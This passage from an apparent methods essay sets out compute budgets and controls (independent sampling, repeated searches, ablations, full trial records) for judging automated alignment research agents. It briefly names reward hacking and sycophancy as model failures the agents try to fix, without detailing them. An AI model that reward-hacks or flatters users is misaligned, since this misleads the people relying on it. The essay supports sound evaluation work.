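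Removing three parts one at a time, with three seeds each, takes nine training runs and 4.5 GPU-hours. Two parts can do the same job, in which case the gain disappears only when both are removed. Before dropping several parts, researchers should therefore test the method with all of them removed together.

Testing on a larger or different model shows whether the method depends on quirks of the model it was developed on. Chen and colleagues ran this check, but only against the untrained versions of the larger models. The comparison should also include the tuned published method and the best sample, because a winner can still improve a larger model after losing its lead over ordinary methods, much as Muon's lead over AdamW shrank with size. On a model three times as large, each training run would take about 1.5 GPU-hours. A failure on the new model is harder to interpret than a success, because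 the method may only need new settings.

### Testing the search

Retraining a winner doesn't show whether a second search would find anything as good. For that, researchers have to repeat the whole search with new seeds, at 75 GPU-hours a time. The number of repeats they need depends on how much the results vary. If the best score from one run has a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between the averages of *a* searches and *b* sampling runs has a standard error of

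$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}}$$

Suppose *s* is 5 points, which is plausible given how much repeated searches differed in the study by Chen and colleagues. With one run of each kind, the standard error is 7.1 points, so only a lead of more than about 14 points would be clear. With three runs of each, a lead of about 8 points would be enough. Ten searches and one sampling run would still leave a standard error of 5.2 points, so both methods need repeated runs.

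Repeats on this scale are feasible, since Chen and colleagues ran 60 searches to test human starting ideas. With about the same amount of compute, they could have measured what the agents' search adds by replacing the 30 searches that started from such ideas with sampling runs.

Researchers should also report every trial and all tuning costs, because a reader who sees only the winner can't tell how much selection lies behind it. For *k* searches that each produce a finalist, Lindauer and Hutter calculate the full cost as

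$$k \times (T_{search} + T_{valid}) + T_{final}$$

where *T*<sub>valid</sub> is the cost of checking one finalist and *T*<sub>final</sub> the cost of training the chosen one. Suppose a team runs three searches, spends 2.5 GPU-hours checking each finalist and then trains the winner once more. The total is 3 × (75 + 2.5) + 0.5 = 233 GPU-hours, about three times what the team would report if it mentioned only the successful search.

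Lindauer and Hutter also count the time spent tuning the search method, and reject phrases such as "We slightly tuned the hyperparameters" as too vague. For research agents, this tuning includes earlier versions of the prompt, abandoned runs and changes to the scoring. The record should mark reruns of an unchanged model and list any excluded methods, with the reason for each exclusion. Freezing each method's write-up before its result comes in, as Chen and colleagues did, is a useful safeguard.

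Keeping such a record takes almost no effort, but reading it takes a lot of work. At the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, each automated alignment run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read the logs often came away with wrong impressions, according to *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Language models' judgement of the research can't yet replace the tests. In the study by Baig and colleagues, the best model agreed with experienced researchers on only 60% of 92 pairs of safety proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance.

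### Dividing 75 GPU-hours

The table compares a thorough version of the protocol with one that costs only as much as the original search.

| Control | Thorough version | GPU-hours | Equal-sum version | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 3 runs of 150 trials | 225 | 1 run of 36 trials | 18 |
| Tuned published method | 3 runs of 150 trials | 225 | 1 run of 36 trials | 18 |
| Repeating the whole search | 2 more searches of 150 trials | 150 | 1 more search of 36 trials | 18 |
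| Fresh seeds and test items | 9 methods, 3 seeds each | 13.5 | 5 methods, 3 seeds each | 7.5 |
| Removing components | 3 parts, 3 seeds each | 4.5 | 3 parts, 3 seeds each | 4.5 |
| Larger model | 3 methods, 3 seeds each | 13.5 | 3 methods, 2 seeds each | 9 |
| Same conditions and a full record | Staff time | about 0 | Staff time | about 0 |
| Total | | 631.5 | | 75 |

The thorough version takes more than eight times as much compute as the search, which few teams would accept for every result. The smaller version is possible because the competitors don't need 150 trials each. Lindauer and Hutter recommend reporting the best result so far at every level of compute. With that record, researchers can compare the best of 36 samples with the agents' best method after 36 trials. The five methods to retrain are the agents' final winner, their best after 36 trials, the second search's winner, the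 best sample and the tuned published method.

The short comparison disadvantages agents if they learn most from later trials. Judging by early progress in the searches by Chen and colleagues, 36 trials would capture about 80% of the final gain. The comparison is also imprecise, because with two searches, one sampling run and the same 5-point variation, only a lead of about 12 points or more would be clear.

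A study of several failures can get a sharper answer with relatively less compute. The ten main searches by Chen and colleagues tried 1,660 methods, which would take about 830 GPU-hours at half an hour each. One sampling run of 36 trials per failure would take 180 GPU-hours, and retraining the best method from search and from sampling for each failure, with three seeds, would add 30. With about a quarter of the compute used for the searches, the study could detect an average lead of about 4.5 points across the ten failures, if chance affects each failure independently. It could not reliably show which failures the search had helped with.

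### What to keep when money is short

Someone deciding whether to deploy a fix should first run the fresh tests on the model that people will use. In the worked example, three retrainings of the winner on the small model and two on the larger one took 4.5 GPU-hours, or 6 per cent of the time used by the search. The number of trials run to find the winner should be on record anyway.

The next priority is to tune the published method for 36 trials and test it in the same way, which would bring the total to 27 GPU-hours. If it works equally well, it may be the better choice because people know more about its side effects. Side effects matter here because all ten of the agents' winning methods lowered the score on following instructions. Removing components comes next, since it may produce a simpler method that does less damage. Independent sampling and repeated searches can wait because they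 mainly show where the fix came from.

To support a claim that automation works, researchers need independent sampling, repeated searches, fresh tests and the full record. They can skip removing components and trying a larger model, which saves 13.5 GPU-hours, because those two controls mostly provide information about the winning method.

Researchers need to keep the tuned published method if they claim that agents do better than existing practice. If they claim only that agents learn from their results, they can drop it and do a second sampling run instead. They should also choose failures that leave room for improvement. Lindauer and Hutter complained that random search often came within 0.5% of the best possible result on NAS benchmarks, which makes a tie there uninformative. Sycophancy, where the agents closed 26% of the headroom, would probably be a better test than reward hacking,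 where they closed 96%.

### Are these controls worth the money?

Equal-compute baselines produce usable methods too, although developers may object that they waste money on methods nobody expects to win. In the mathematical tests by Gideoni and colleagues, independent sampling found the best result of the three approaches on sums and differences of sets. A team that spends half its budget on sampling is therefore still looking for a fix. If sampling does as well as the agents, the team can use the simpler procedure next time.

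The objection is stronger when each trial takes a lot of compute. The week-long searches on larger open models could use about 16,000 GPU-hours each, and Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will appear only when models work on a task for days. Few groups would have enough compute to run an equal baseline for such a search. The rest can run the comparison on smaller models and state that the large search had no such control, though the result may not carry over to larger models.

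It is also fair to object that a useful fix needs no proof of how it was found. Gideoni and colleagues similarly argue that AlphaEvolve's discoveries are valuable in themselves but don't prove that its search method is good. Someone who only wants to use the fix can therefore skip the repeated searches, but still needs to know how many methods the developers tried, because the best score out of 150 needs a fresh test more urgently than the score of a single method chosen in advance.
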